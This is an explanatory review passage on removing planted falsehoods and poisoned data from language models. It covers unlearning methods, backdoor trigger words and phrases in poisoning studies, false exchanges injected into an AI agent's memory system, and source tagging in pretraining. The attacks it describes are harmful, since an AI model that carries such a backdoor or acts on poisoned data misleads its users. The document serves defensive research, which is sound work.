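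Claude sometimes searched the web without citing its sources, so the researchers had to read its answers to work out which ones it had used. Studies that count only links may miss some of the influence.

As a partial solution, the Global Disinformation Index proposes a regularly updated list of sites to exclude from web searches. Unlike exclusion from training, this takes effect without a new model. In a test on Claude, a list of 191 sites reduced the number of answers with listed sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number of answers that agreed with the disputed claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample was too small to detect a modest effect, so the test doesn't show whether the list made the answers more accurate.

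## Making a trained model unlearn planted falsehoods

A developer who learns of a campaign only after training can try to change the existing model's weights instead of training a new one. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods. In tests, some methods have restored nearly all the knowledge that planted text had damaged, while others have made the model worse.

### Removing documents or removing an idea

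Triantafillou and colleagues define untraining by comparison with retraining. A developer who wants to remove a forget set could retrain from scratch without it, or run an untraining algorithm on the existing model. Training involves chance, such as the order of the documents, so either procedure could produce many different sets of weights. Untraining succeeds if both procedures are about equally likely to produce any given kind of model. In the formal version, which comes from Neel and colleagues (2021), two inequalities must hold for every set R of possible models:

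Pr(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(treated model is in R) + δ

Pr(treated model is in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in R) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ set a stricter standard. If both are 0, the two procedures are statistically identical. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, each procedure is at most about 10.5% more likely than the other to produce a given kind of model.

By this definition, a successfully treated model may still predict the forget set well. Suppose the forget set is the 34 articles that the "International Burke Institute" copied from other sites. If the originals are also in the corpus, a model retrained without the copies would hardly differ from the existing one, so the right treatment would change almost nothing. An algorithm that made the model bad at predicting those articles might look successful, but the result would differ from the retrained model.

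Unlearning in the stricter sense aims to match a model retrained without any document that shows a certain idea or behavior, including documents the developer has not found. This is the same as matching a model retrained without the forget set only if the forget set already contains every such document.

Untraining is the right method for an exposed campaign if investigators have found all of it, which they can rarely know. Otherwise, the right method is unlearning, but it should target the campaign rather than its claim. In the earlier example with 100 documents, unlearning claim B would also erase what the model learned from the honest authors.

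Triantafillou and colleagues point out that an incomplete forget set (a partial sample of the data to be unlearned) does not determine which pattern it represents. If fifteen documents share a sponsor and a claim, it is hard to specify which of the two an algorithm should remove, and an algorithm that generalizes from them may remove the claim wherever it appears.

### How the algorithms change the weights

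*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) compared three algorithms that further train the model using only the unwanted documents (the forget set) and some ordinary text (the retain set). The algorithms make the text in the forget set less likely, and train as usual on the retain set so that the model keeps its general abilities. All three minimize the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss, with a multiplier that sets how much the retain set counts.

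The algorithms differ in their forget loss. Let p be the probability the model now gives to the actual next token in an unwanted document, and p₀ the probability it gave before unlearning.

Gradient ascent uses the average of log p as its forget loss. The program computes the adjustment that would make the token more likely, as in normal training, and then applies the opposite. Log p has no lower limit (it is about -2.3 when p is 0.1 and -6.9 when p is 0.001), so the loss can always fall further and the method has no natural stopping point.

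The KL method uses the model's probabilities for every token that could come next, not just the actual one. It measures how much these probabilities differ from the model's earlier ones using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the sum of P(v) × log(P(v)/P₀(v)) over the whole vocabulary, where P(v) is the probability the model now gives to token v and P₀(v) is the probability it gave before. The forget loss is the negative of the average divergence, so training pushes the model's predictions on the unwanted text away from what they were. Elsewhere, researchers often use the same measure as a penalty that keeps the model close to the original on text it should retain.

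Negative preference optimization, or NPO, treats each unwanted token as a rejected answer. Its forget loss is the average of (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p is the token's current probability, p₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β controls how quickly the downward push on p weakens as p falls. At the start, NPO pushes log p down as hard as gradient ascent does. With β set to 1, the push falls to 18% of gradient ascent's when p is a tenth of p₀, and to 2% when p is a hundredth of p₀.

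Better timing cannot always make gradient ascent work. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) applied it to image classifiers and compared 100 treated models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the models or ruined them. The researchers attribute this to patterns that the forget set shares with the rest of the data, since damaging the model's predictions on one also damages them on the other. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, combining ascent on the forget set with normal training on the rest can be worse than doing nothing, because it can move the weights away from the retrained solution from the first step.

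### Do the true facts come back?

RESTOR tests whether unlearning restores the correct answers a model gave before it was trained on falsehoods. Rezaei and colleagues collected 1,051 facts about 50 people from the database Wikidata, such as their occupations and birthplaces. Meta's Llama-3 8B gave the correct answer for 65.8% of them. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each containing five false claims about one person, so that each claim appeared about 60 times. One sample passage described the American politician Aaron Burr as a member of the Miami Heat basketball team.

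The researchers trained the model further on these passages, applied each algorithm with the passages as the forget set, and asked about the facts again. They never gave the algorithms the correct answers, and they varied how many true statements about other subjects each passage contained. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which was 65.8% for the clean model.

| True statements mixed into each passage | After training on the passages | After gradient ascent | After KL | After NPO |
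|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 45.2 | 64.9 |
| 10 | 49.4 | 32.7 | 41.8 | 62.8 |
| 15 | 50.4 | 34.9 | 47.5 | 64.0 |
| 20 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 42.0 | 63.4 |
| 25 | 44.5 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 |

NPO brought accuracy to within about three points of the clean model in every row. Gradient ascent always lowered accuracy further, and KL usually did. Passages that mixed falsehoods with true statements did much more damage than passages that contained only falsehoods, which did little. This is worrying because material from real campaigns, such as state-scripted news in China, also contains many ordinary facts.

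The three methods removed false answers much more often than they restored correct ones. With 20 true statements per passage, gradient ascent removed the false answer for about 88% of the facts that the model had lost, but it restored the correct answer for only 21% and left a new wrong answer for the other 66%. NPO removed 94% and restored 73%, while KL removed 89% and restored 39%. A developer who checked only whether the falsehood was gone would have rated the three methods almost equally. Gradient ascent also spoiled 32% of the answers that had stayed correct through the false training, compared with less than 4% for NPO.

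Rezaei and colleagues found that gradient ascent moved probability from the false answers to other plausible wrong ones, while NPO moved it back to the original answers. They do not know why. One possible reason is that NPO stops pushing down the false answer sooner. Suppose a damaged model gives the false birthplace 60%, the true one 30% and all others 10%. If unlearning removed only the false answer and kept the others in proportion, the true one would rise to 75%. A method that keeps pushing after the false answer is gone may change the ranking of the remaining answers.

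The weaker algorithms, gradient ascent and KL, did better in other conditions. On a second set of passages, which GPT-4 wrote from different prompts, gradient ascent raised accuracy from 39.8% to 53.3% and KL raised it to 57.0%, though NPO still led with 62.1%. Both also improved when the forget set contained only the false statements. In the condition with 20 true statements, this change raised KL's accuracy from 42.0% to 57.7%. Many web pages that matched Chinese state text also contained other text, so a developer using these methods should put only the matching passage in the forget set.

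NPO sometimes failed too. With Mistral 7B, the false passages lowered accuracy from 52.0% to 35.0%, and NPO raised it only to 42.5%. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five people from their list, so that an account of Beyoncé's solo career became one about Jacques Cousteau. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no algorithm raised it above 32.4%.

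Recovery also depended on how well the model had answered before the falsehoods were planted. The model usually recovered facts such as citizenship, but usually not causes of death or awards. This matters because some propaganda concerns subjects that other media barely cover. If a planted article was the model's main source on a village battle, the model may have no earlier answer to recover.

RESTOR is easier than a real cleanup in several ways. The model learned the falsehoods last, after the facts, and the researchers made the false training and the unlearning adjust the same parts of the network. The damage was also partly general, because training on false facts about 25 people lowered accuracy on another 25 almost as much. NPO may therefore have reversed a tendency to answer certain kinds of question wrongly, which is simpler than removing many separate claims. The test used direct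 questions about facts, so it could not detect the hidden effects on later decisions that Tian and Rizoiu found, or a change in how favorably a model describes a government. Triantafillou and colleagues cite further experiments in which models treated with gradient ascent or NPO stopped producing the unwanted text but still expressed its content in other words.

### Tests on deliberately planted data

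RESTOR's falsehoods were ordinary prose, but security researchers also test unlearning on data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to produce a particular fault. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods using the complete list of planted examples and up to 10% of the original training's computation. They ran the tests on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that they had trained to judge whether movie reviews were positive. No method matched retraining across the different kinds of planted data.

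In one of the GPT-2 tests, planted reviews made the model give a wrong response whenever a review contained a chosen word, such as "Disney". None of the methods the researchers tried removed this fault. They had more success with planted images meant to lower a classifier's overall accuracy. Continuing to train on the clean images raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Gradient ascent lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories, but it helped against some other kinds of planted images.

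Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) found a similar pattern in *MUBox*, which compared 23 methods, including retraining, on image classifiers. How well a method removed planted data depended heavily on the kind of attack. A good result against one kind is therefore weak evidence that the method will work against another, and even weaker evidence that it will work against propaganda.

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures, both tested on simpler models. Planted examples shift the weights further than ordinary ones, so limited compute may not be enough to shift them back. They also shift the weights in directions that ordinary examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change. The researchers conclude that complete removal requires a method that trains against the planted examples. NPO does this, but it was not among the eight methods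 they tested.

These attackers designed their examples to cause technical faults. A propaganda article is written in ordinary language and may change the weights more like an honest article does, so the poisoning results may make propaganda look harder to unlearn than it is. But the experiments also make the developer's task easier in one respect, because they supply a complete list of the poisoned examples.

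### When the developer knows only part of the campaign

Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied unlearning when the developer lacks a complete list of the manipulated data. They manipulated 1% of an image dataset and found that even when a developer knew 80% of the manipulated images, retraining without those images did not remove the harmful effect, because the new model learned it again from the remaining 20%. For this reason, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says that a model retrained after removing only the known examples is not the gold standard when the list is incomplete.

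Selective Synaptic Dampening did better than retraining. It estimates how important each weight is to the known planted examples and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks weights that are far more important to the planted examples, in proportion to the difference. At one setting, a weight 25 times as important to them shrinks to 4% of its value. Goel and colleagues found that the method worked against one kind of attack when only 10% of the manipulated images had been identified.

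In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved the importance estimates and the choice of settings. They tested cases in which the developer knew of anywhere from one planted image to all of them. On average, their method restored the correct answer for 93.7% of the affected images, compared with 83.4% for the original version and 40.7% for retraining. It lowered the model's general accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the original.

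In the main tests, every planted image carried the same small pattern of white pixels. A few examples were enough to locate the weights that responded to the pattern, and shrinking those weights also removed the effect of the planted images that hadn't been found. Articles in an influence campaign vary in subject, wording and language, so they may have no comparable feature. The method is more likely to work on a campaign that repeats one false story.

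Sometimes a developer has a suspicious answer but no list of planted examples. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces a wrong image classification back to the training examples behind it. The method estimates how much each example contributed to the output, then alters the image and its label and estimates again. The contribution of planted examples drops consistently, while that of clean examples shows no clear pattern. The developer can then remove the flagged examples and retrain. In tests with three kinds of attack, this removed the attack's effect more successfully than the other detection methods tested.

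In the same study, retraining and continued training tolerated it well when innocent data was flagged by mistake. Selective Synaptic Dampening and some ascent-based methods lost much more accuracy, because they damage whatever the model learned from the flagged examples. Investigators of influence campaigns also make mistakes, so a developer who is unsure of a list has a reason to leave the listed documents out of training rather than use dampening or ascent.

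*RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) tests a method for language models that needs only a small set of the unwanted examples, called the forget set, and about three times as much clean text. The method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the clean text, and weights each example using estimates of how strongly the examples affect one another. In the test, the planted examples made up about 10% of the training data and linked trigger phrases to invented science-fiction answers, such as the claim that Bitcoin can be acquired only by telepathy.

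After RapidUn, the model gave fewer of these answers than after gradient ascent or two other methods, including in response to new, similar trigger phrases. On Llama-3 8B, RapidUn ran 77 times faster than retraining on the clean data, but that retraining was a short fine-tuning run that changed only a small set of added weights, not pretraining. The planted examples again had triggers in common, and persuasive articles may have no such shared feature.

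### Falsehoods that survive in another language

Covert campaigns such as the Pravda network often publish in many languages. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, tested whether unlearning a falsehood in one language also removes it from the others. They trained nine versions of Llama-3 8B, each on 10,000 English articles about real news and 2,000 articles with false additions in one of nine languages. One addition was the claim that artworks in a New York museum contained subliminal messages. The models repeated the false claims in other languages, though most often when the question was in the language of the planted articles.

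The researchers then applied gradient ascent to newly written articles that contained the same false claims, along with normal training on real news. Because these articles were not the original planted text, the method was closer to unlearning an idea than to untraining documents. When the planted articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers across all languages.

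The treatment worked less well when the planted articles were in a language other than English. Treatment in English removed 90% of the false answers to English questions but only 55% of those in the language of the planted articles, and further training did not improve that second figure. Treatment in the language of the planted articles removed 97% of the false answers in that language but increased those in English by 11%. Treatment in 20 languages that the training articles had not used increased false answers by 30% in English and by 117% in the four tested languages with little training data, which included Hausa and Armenian.

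A forget set that was half in English and half in the language of the planted articles removed nearly all the false answers in every language tested. It also did less harm to the model's general abilities than a forget set only in the planted articles' language. In a separate check on mathematics and science questions in English, accuracy stayed at 92% with the mixed set but fell to 67% with the single-language set.

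Lu and Koehn think gradient ascent finds shortcuts that suppress a claim in one language without removing what the model has learned. If so, a developer who tests only in English could release a model that still repeats a Russian falsehood to Russian speakers. When the original language is unknown, Lu and Koehn suggest translating the false story into several languages and checking which version the model predicts unusually well. Each of their models learned falsehoods in only one language, so they did not test a campaign that plants the same story in dozens of languages at once.

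### Is retraining the only remedy?

DFRLab's view that only a full retrain can undo harmful training is right if the remedy must come with a guarantee. Retraining without every planted document meets the formal definition of unlearning exactly. The faster methods have done well on particular tests, but this does not prove that a document's influence is gone. A developer who promises complete removal needs to retrain, or to have split the training data in advance as Bourtoule and colleagues proposed.

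The view is too strong as a description of how models behave. NPO restored most of the lost answers in RESTOR's main tests, and the combined treatment in two languages removed nearly all of the false claims in Lu and Koehn's study. Retraining can also fail if the list is incomplete. Potion did much better than retraining then, though only on images that shared a flaw.

A developer could treat the current model with NPO as soon as a campaign comes to light and also exclude the documents from the next training run. Before releasing the treated model, it should check for new wrong answers and test whether the falsehoods persist in paraphrased questions and other languages. It should run the same tests on the untreated model to see whether the treatment made anything worse. None of these experiments tried to make a model unlearn a real influence campaign from its pretraining data, where planted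 articles are mixed with honest reporting on the same events.

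## An experiment that filtered, down-weighted and labeled the same text

A developer preparing a new training run can exclude exposed documents, give them less weight or label them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is a useful starting point because it compared versions of all three on models with the same design and training budget. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and the study aimed to suppress offensive, private or badly formatted text rather than covert influence.

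### Six ways to train on the same text

An automatic scorer first gave each sentence s a reward R(s), which was 0 for a harmless sentence and more negative for a worse one. Each training method then adjusted the model's weights to maximize a different quantity, its objective. In the table, p(w) is the probability the model assigns to word w given the text before it, and log p(s) is the sum of log p(w) over the words in the sentence.

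| Method | What each sentence adds to the objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | log p(s) |
| Filtering | log p(s) if the average reward of the whole document is above a cutoff t, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional training | log p(tag) + log p(s after the tag), where the tag is "good" if R(s) is at least t and "bad" otherwise |
| Unlikelihood | log p(s) if R(s) is above t, otherwise α × the sum of log(1 − p(w)) |
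| Reward-weighted regression | exp(R(s)/β) × log p(s) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | α × the sum of exp((R(s) − V(w))/β) × log p(w), minus (1 − α) × the sum of (V(w) − R(s))² |

Filtering excludes text, conditional training labels it, and the two regression methods down-weight it. After conditional training, the developer places the "good" tag before anything the model writes. In the second regression method, V(w) is the model's own estimate of the sentence's reward, so a sentence counts for more if its reward is higher than that estimate. Unlikelihood trains against bad sentences, much like the unlearning algorithms in RESTOR, but from the start of training. The researchers chose the cutoff t and the numbers α and β for each task.

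Suppose a harmless sentence has a reward of 0, an insult has a reward of −0.9, and the model gives the next word in each a probability of 0.2. The next table shows how strongly each method pushes up log p(w) for that word, relative to 1 for ordinary training. It uses the researchers' settings for offensive text (α is 1 for unlikelihood and 0.5 for advantage-weighted regression, and β is 1) and assumes that V is −0.45 for both words.

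| Method | Push on the harmless word | Push on the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering, if the sentences are in separate documents | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional training | 1, after the "good" tag | 1, after the "bad" tag |
| Unlikelihood | 1 | −0.25 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 1 | 0.41 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 0.78 | 0.32 |

If the two sentences were in the same document, the document's average reward would be −0.45 and the filter would drop both. In conditional training, the model still trains on the insult at full weight, but learns it as text that follows the "bad" tag.

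Reward-weighted regression still learns a good deal from the insult. Rewards for offensive text cannot fall below −1, so when β is 1, even the worst sentence keeps 37% of its normal weight. If β were 0.1, the insult would keep less than 0.01%, which is almost the same as deleting it. Advantage-weighted regression has a further weakness, because if V learned to predict every reward exactly, R(s) − V(w) would always be 0 and the method would weight all sentences equally.

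### What the models wrote and what they could still do

Each model had 124 million weights and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The first task was to avoid offensive text, which a classifier scored from 0 to 1. The second was to avoid personal information, and software counted items such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. The third used Python code, and the scorer counted violations of the language's style guide.

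Korbak and colleagues measured unwanted output by generating 4,096 samples from each model and scoring them with the same tools that had scored the training text. The average offensiveness score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training. They measured retained ability by using the Kullback-Leibler divergence to calculate how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Only conditional training achieved one of the best trade-offs between the two measures in all three tasks.

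Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted output, but it lowered the model's ability more than any other method in the tasks on personal information and code. The two down-weighting methods reduced unwanted output only slightly and also hurt ability a lot. Unlikelihood worked well against offensive text but did little in the other two tasks.

The researchers also gave the models further training on eight language-understanding tasks from a benchmark called GLUE. The table shows their average scores.

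| Method used in pretraining | Offensive-text models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression on offensive text lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Down-weighting may not be the only reason, because on offensive text the two regression methods processed 1,024 examples per weight update, while the other methods processed 64. With the same amount of text, the regression methods made about one sixteenth as many updates. For personal information, all the methods processed 64 examples per update, and the regression methods scored much closer to the rest.

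Reward-weighted regression also hardly down-weighted personal information. The reward was minus the number of personal items per character, and β was 10, so a 50-character sentence with one name would have a reward of −0.02 and keep 99.8% of its weight. The researchers chose their settings based on the results, so stronger down-weighting may have reduced the model's ability too much. But their experiment is weak evidence about the effect of giving exposed documents, for example, one fifth of their normal weight.

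However, filtering and both regression methods matched or beat labeling (conditional training) on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working programs.

The researchers then tested the models with adversarial prompts, which another language model wrote to provoke unwanted output. Over ten rounds, it based new prompts on those that had worked best. Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust methods. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced responses with an average offensiveness of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the conditionally trained model. But unlikelihood was the most robust method for offensive text and the least robust for personal information. No method was safe, since the prompts were still becoming more effective after ten rounds.

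Tagging also worked better when it began at the start of training than when it was added later. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found something similar when they inserted short comments on values into about a tenth of the documents used to train models with 3 billion weights. Comments added only at the end helped against adversarial prompts but, unlike comments included from the start, did not change how the models resolved moral dilemmas.

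### Why labeling came out ahead

In the earlier example with 100 documents, labeling and exclusion gave identical results because the learner had enough text either way. In Korbak and colleagues' experiment, filtering left too little text. In comments on *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers said their filter kept the best 25% of documents and the model trained on them four times. The conditionally trained model could learn grammar, facts and style from the entire collection.

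*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports this explanation. A model trained on unfiltered web text predicted text better than models trained on filtered versions if it was large enough and trained for long enough.

The tags also marked individual sentences, while the filter kept or dropped whole documents, and the researchers found that tagging sentences worked much better than tagging documents. The tags set a stricter standard than the filter, with only about the safest 5% of sentences tagged "good". So some of labeling's advantage may come from finer sorting and a stricter standard rather than from keeping the bad text.

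Korbak (2024) explains the method with Bayes' rule in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*. The probability of a text after the "good" tag is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the scorer would call it good. The model can therefore learn what bad text looks like and still avoid writing it when the tag is "good".

An influence campaign usually makes up much less of the corpus than the 75% of documents that this filter removed. For instance, documents that matched Chinese state text made up 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Excluding them would reduce general ability only slightly, so labeling would have a smaller advantage. The advantage could still be large on a subject such as party plenums, where matching pages make up nearly a quarter of the text.

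### From offensive sentences to hidden sponsors

The scorers in Korbak and colleagues' experiment could label every sentence automatically because a classifier can detect something like an insult from the text alone. A classifier cannot determine from an article's wording who paid for it, so labels for covert influence have to come from investigators, who find only some of the documents. The experiment does not show how well tagging works when much of the bad text is untagged or wrongly tagged as good.

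The experiment also measured what the models wrote rather than what they treated as true. The paper mentions falsehoods as a problem with web text, but none of its three tasks tested for them, and Korbak's thesis lists truthfulness among the problems still to solve. A model can stop producing an insult without losing anything that matters to its other answers, but a planted claim about a war can affect answers that never state it, as Tian and Rizoiu found with their false facts.

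Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, show that a model can learn about people while rarely writing their names. They trained a model on profiles of fictional authors but gave the names zero weight, so the model could read them as context but was not rewarded for predicting them. It then used a name in 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% after ordinary training. It still answered 20.8% of questions about the authors fully correctly, compared with 28.2% after ordinary training and 3.5% before any training on the profiles.

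If a developer gave zero weight only to a campaign's slogans, the model might likewise stop repeating them but still learn the claims around them. A test that searched for the slogans would not detect that the model had learned those claims.

The same study gives a reason to keep some bad text. A model that read offensive Reddit comments with zero weight on the offensive parts became better at recognizing such text without writing more of it. Training on harmless Reddit comments did not have this effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that models could still recognize a subject such as medicine after a filter had removed it from their training text, especially if the models were large. But it points out that recognizing offensive text is harder, because a model will have seen the same words used harmlessly. Propaganda written in ordinary language is probably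 more like offensive text than like medicine in this respect.

Labeling teaches the model to produce the labeled text on request, a risk that exclusion avoids. The researchers said in the discussion of their blog post that the model tended to write offensive text when they gave it the "bad" tag. Few sentences were tagged "good", so much of the text after the "bad" tag was harmless. A tag used only for one campaign would prompt the model to repeat the sponsor's claims more directly. Wang and colleagues warn that users could manipulate such tags in a model whose weights are public.

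### Down-weighting by origin in an assistant's memory

Developers can also weight documents when a system retrieves them, which does not require a new model. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, his company's memory system for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Aegis stores text from earlier sessions so that an agent can look it up later.

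The test used 120 questions about past conversations, each with about 250 stored exchanges. Karunanidhi added three false exchanges per question, about 1.2% of the total. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and the false exchange gave the number as 15. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The system's screening program, which caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, blocked none of the 360 false exchanges. They contained no suspicious wording, and the program had no independent way to check the facts.

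Aegis ranks stored texts by a score that includes two terms for similarity and origin:

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the origin

Trust depends only on how a text arrived, not on whether it is true. It is 0 for text from an untrusted channel, such as a web page, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. The default weights were a = 0.60 for similarity and b = 0.15 for trust, so an untrusted text outranked a trusted one whenever its similarity was more than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175 higher. The false exchanges reused the wording of the questions and had a similarity advantage of 0.32. The default weights therefore made almost no difference, and 31.7% of answers were correct.

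Karunanidhi then changed a to 0.45 and b to 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544. The share of correct answers rose to 47.5%, and a false exchange ranked first for 2% of questions, down from 87% under the default weights. He built two more collections to test how this change affected honest text from untrusted channels. The table compares the share of correct answers with origin ignored and with the raised weight.

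| What the memory contained | Origin ignored | Raised weight on origin |
|---|---|---|
| False exchanges, everything else trusted | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| False exchanges, plus many harmless but irrelevant untrusted ones | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false exchanges, but the ones containing the answers were untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% looks better than it is, because none of the harmless untrusted exchanges contained an answer, so removing them only reduced clutter. In the last collection, the system retrieved no exchanges that contained an answer, and the agent usually said it did not know, which is at least better than repeating a falsehood.

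The scoring formula explains the collapse. An honest untrusted text with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. A trusted text that has little to do with the question, with a similarity of 0.4, scores 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.425 and ranks higher. With about 250 exchanges to choose from, the system had enough of these weaker matches to fill all 15 search results. In the first collection, false exchanges still made up 8.8% of what the system retrieved because their wording matched the questions so closely.

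Karunanidhi concludes that no value of b would work for this kind of formula, but he tested only two settings on one system, so the conclusion depends on his argument about the values in between. He suggests, but has not tested, limiting how many retrieved texts may come from untrusted channels, which would still allow an untrusted text when it is the only one with the answer.

For exposed influence documents, the damage would depend on how broadly a developer applied the lower weight. Lowering the rank of 88 known Pravda sites would affect few honest publishers, but doing the same to every unfamiliar website would also hide local newspapers and eyewitness accounts. Even a narrow list could hide something a user needs, such as the Russian defense ministry's statement when the user asks what the ministry claimed.

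The attacker in this test was also unusually weak. Karunanidhi's false exchanges came from a single attempt, with no adjustment to beat the ranking, and all had the correct origin label. A network that copies TASS stories to new domains can avoid a label that applies only to TASS.

### Down-weighting influence documents in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues weighted text by its content, and Karunanidhi did not change the model. The closest evidence on influence text in pretraining comes from Graf and colleagues, who varied the amount of planted text but not its weight per word. Cutting the number of planted passages to a tenth should have roughly the same effect as giving each passage a tenth of its original weight.

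In the smallest model, reducing the planted share from 0.1% to 0.01% cut the shift toward the promoted company from 18.6 to 9.5 percentage points. In the largest, which had 1.3 billion weights, the shift fell only from 19.0 to 18.7 points. By contrast, in the 100-document example, counting each planted document as one fifth of a document more than halved the false answers.

The comparison may make down-weighting look less effective than it is. Graf and colleagues counted how often a model preferred the promoted company but not how strongly, so a model could become much less biased and still make the same choice. Instruction training also removed most of the shift in the largest model, regardless of what share of the text was planted.

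A developer cannot use these results to choose a weight for documents from an exposed campaign. A weight of one tenth may change little in a large model, and a weight close to zero effectively excludes the documents.

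## Source tags in pretraining: does a model heed them?

A developer can keep exposed documents at full weight and add a source tag to the text. The tag could be a web address, a special token reserved for bad text, or a plain-language warning that the text is false or that a hidden sponsor planted it. Researchers have mostly added addresses to make training more efficient, and special tokens to stop models from writing harmful text. Keeping a model from accepting a false claim is a different goal, so good results with addresses or tokens don't show that a written warning would work.

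### Web addresses in front of documents

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model reads the address but trains only on predicting the document. In the last 10%, called the cooldown, the documents have no addresses, so that the finished model also works when users don't supply one.

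The researchers trained a model with 1.6 billion weights this way on 160 billion tokens, and it averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so MeCo used a third less data. The next table shows how models trained on 160 billion tokens scored on questions without addresses.

| Where the training text had addresses | Average score |
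|---|---|
| Nowhere | 55.7 |
| On every document | 50.3 |
| On 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| On every document until the last 10% of training (MeCo) | 56.7 |

The one-point improvement was uneven. MeCo scored higher than the standard model on seven tests and lower on three. The researchers trained each model only once. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, MeCo scored 38.5, compared with 35.2 for the standard model. But a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens scored 37.8, so most of that increase may reflect better training in general.

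Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit came from showing the model which documents belonged together rather than from the names themselves. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favor useful sources, or may only organize the text better without judging its quality, but they don't know which.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) found a similar saving. A model trained with addresses matched a 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens. Detailed quality scores worked equally well, but broad categories did not speed up training. Combining addresses with quality scores didn't help further, so a developer who adds a second tag can't assume that the model will use both. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), addresses also made a model's predictions of its training text improve faster.

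An address in the prompt can also steer a finished model. Gao and colleagues gave the MeCo model questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, without worked examples. It answered 54.7% correctly with no address and 60.9% after the address of a trivia site. The address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered accuracy by only about one point, to 53.6%. The researchers also invented an address to suit each of their ten tests, such as "factquizmaster.com". These addresses raised the model's average score from 56.7 to 57.2.

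Address tags are also less useful for covert influence because they identify the publisher and not the sponsor. When a biotech company's website carries text scripted by the Chinese state, the tag would show the company's address. Addresses would work better for the Pravda network, whose pages would at least share a few dozen recognizable tags, but the model would still have to learn from other text that those sites are unreliable.

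### Tags can make short prompts harder

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues found a drawback of tagging in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They used artificial languages, which let them control exactly what a tag revealed. A program built each sentence by starting with one symbol and replacing every symbol with two or three others, in five rounds. For each round, it randomly chose one of two sets of replacement rules, which gave 32 possible combinations.

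Half of the training sentences had tags that revealed the choice of rules at one, three or all five levels, and the rest had blank placeholders. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence without tags and checked whether its completion was grammatical. The table shows the percentage of correct completions.

| Levels revealed by the tags | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given |
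|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 |
| 1 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 |

Given only five symbols, the models trained with detailed tags almost always failed. Higuchi and colleagues also tried to tell from the models' internal activity which rules had been chosen. At this length, they did little better than chance for the models trained with tags at three or five levels, probably because these models had relied on tags to identify the rules and so had learned less about inferring them from the sentence. Longer prompts contained enough evidence to make up for this.

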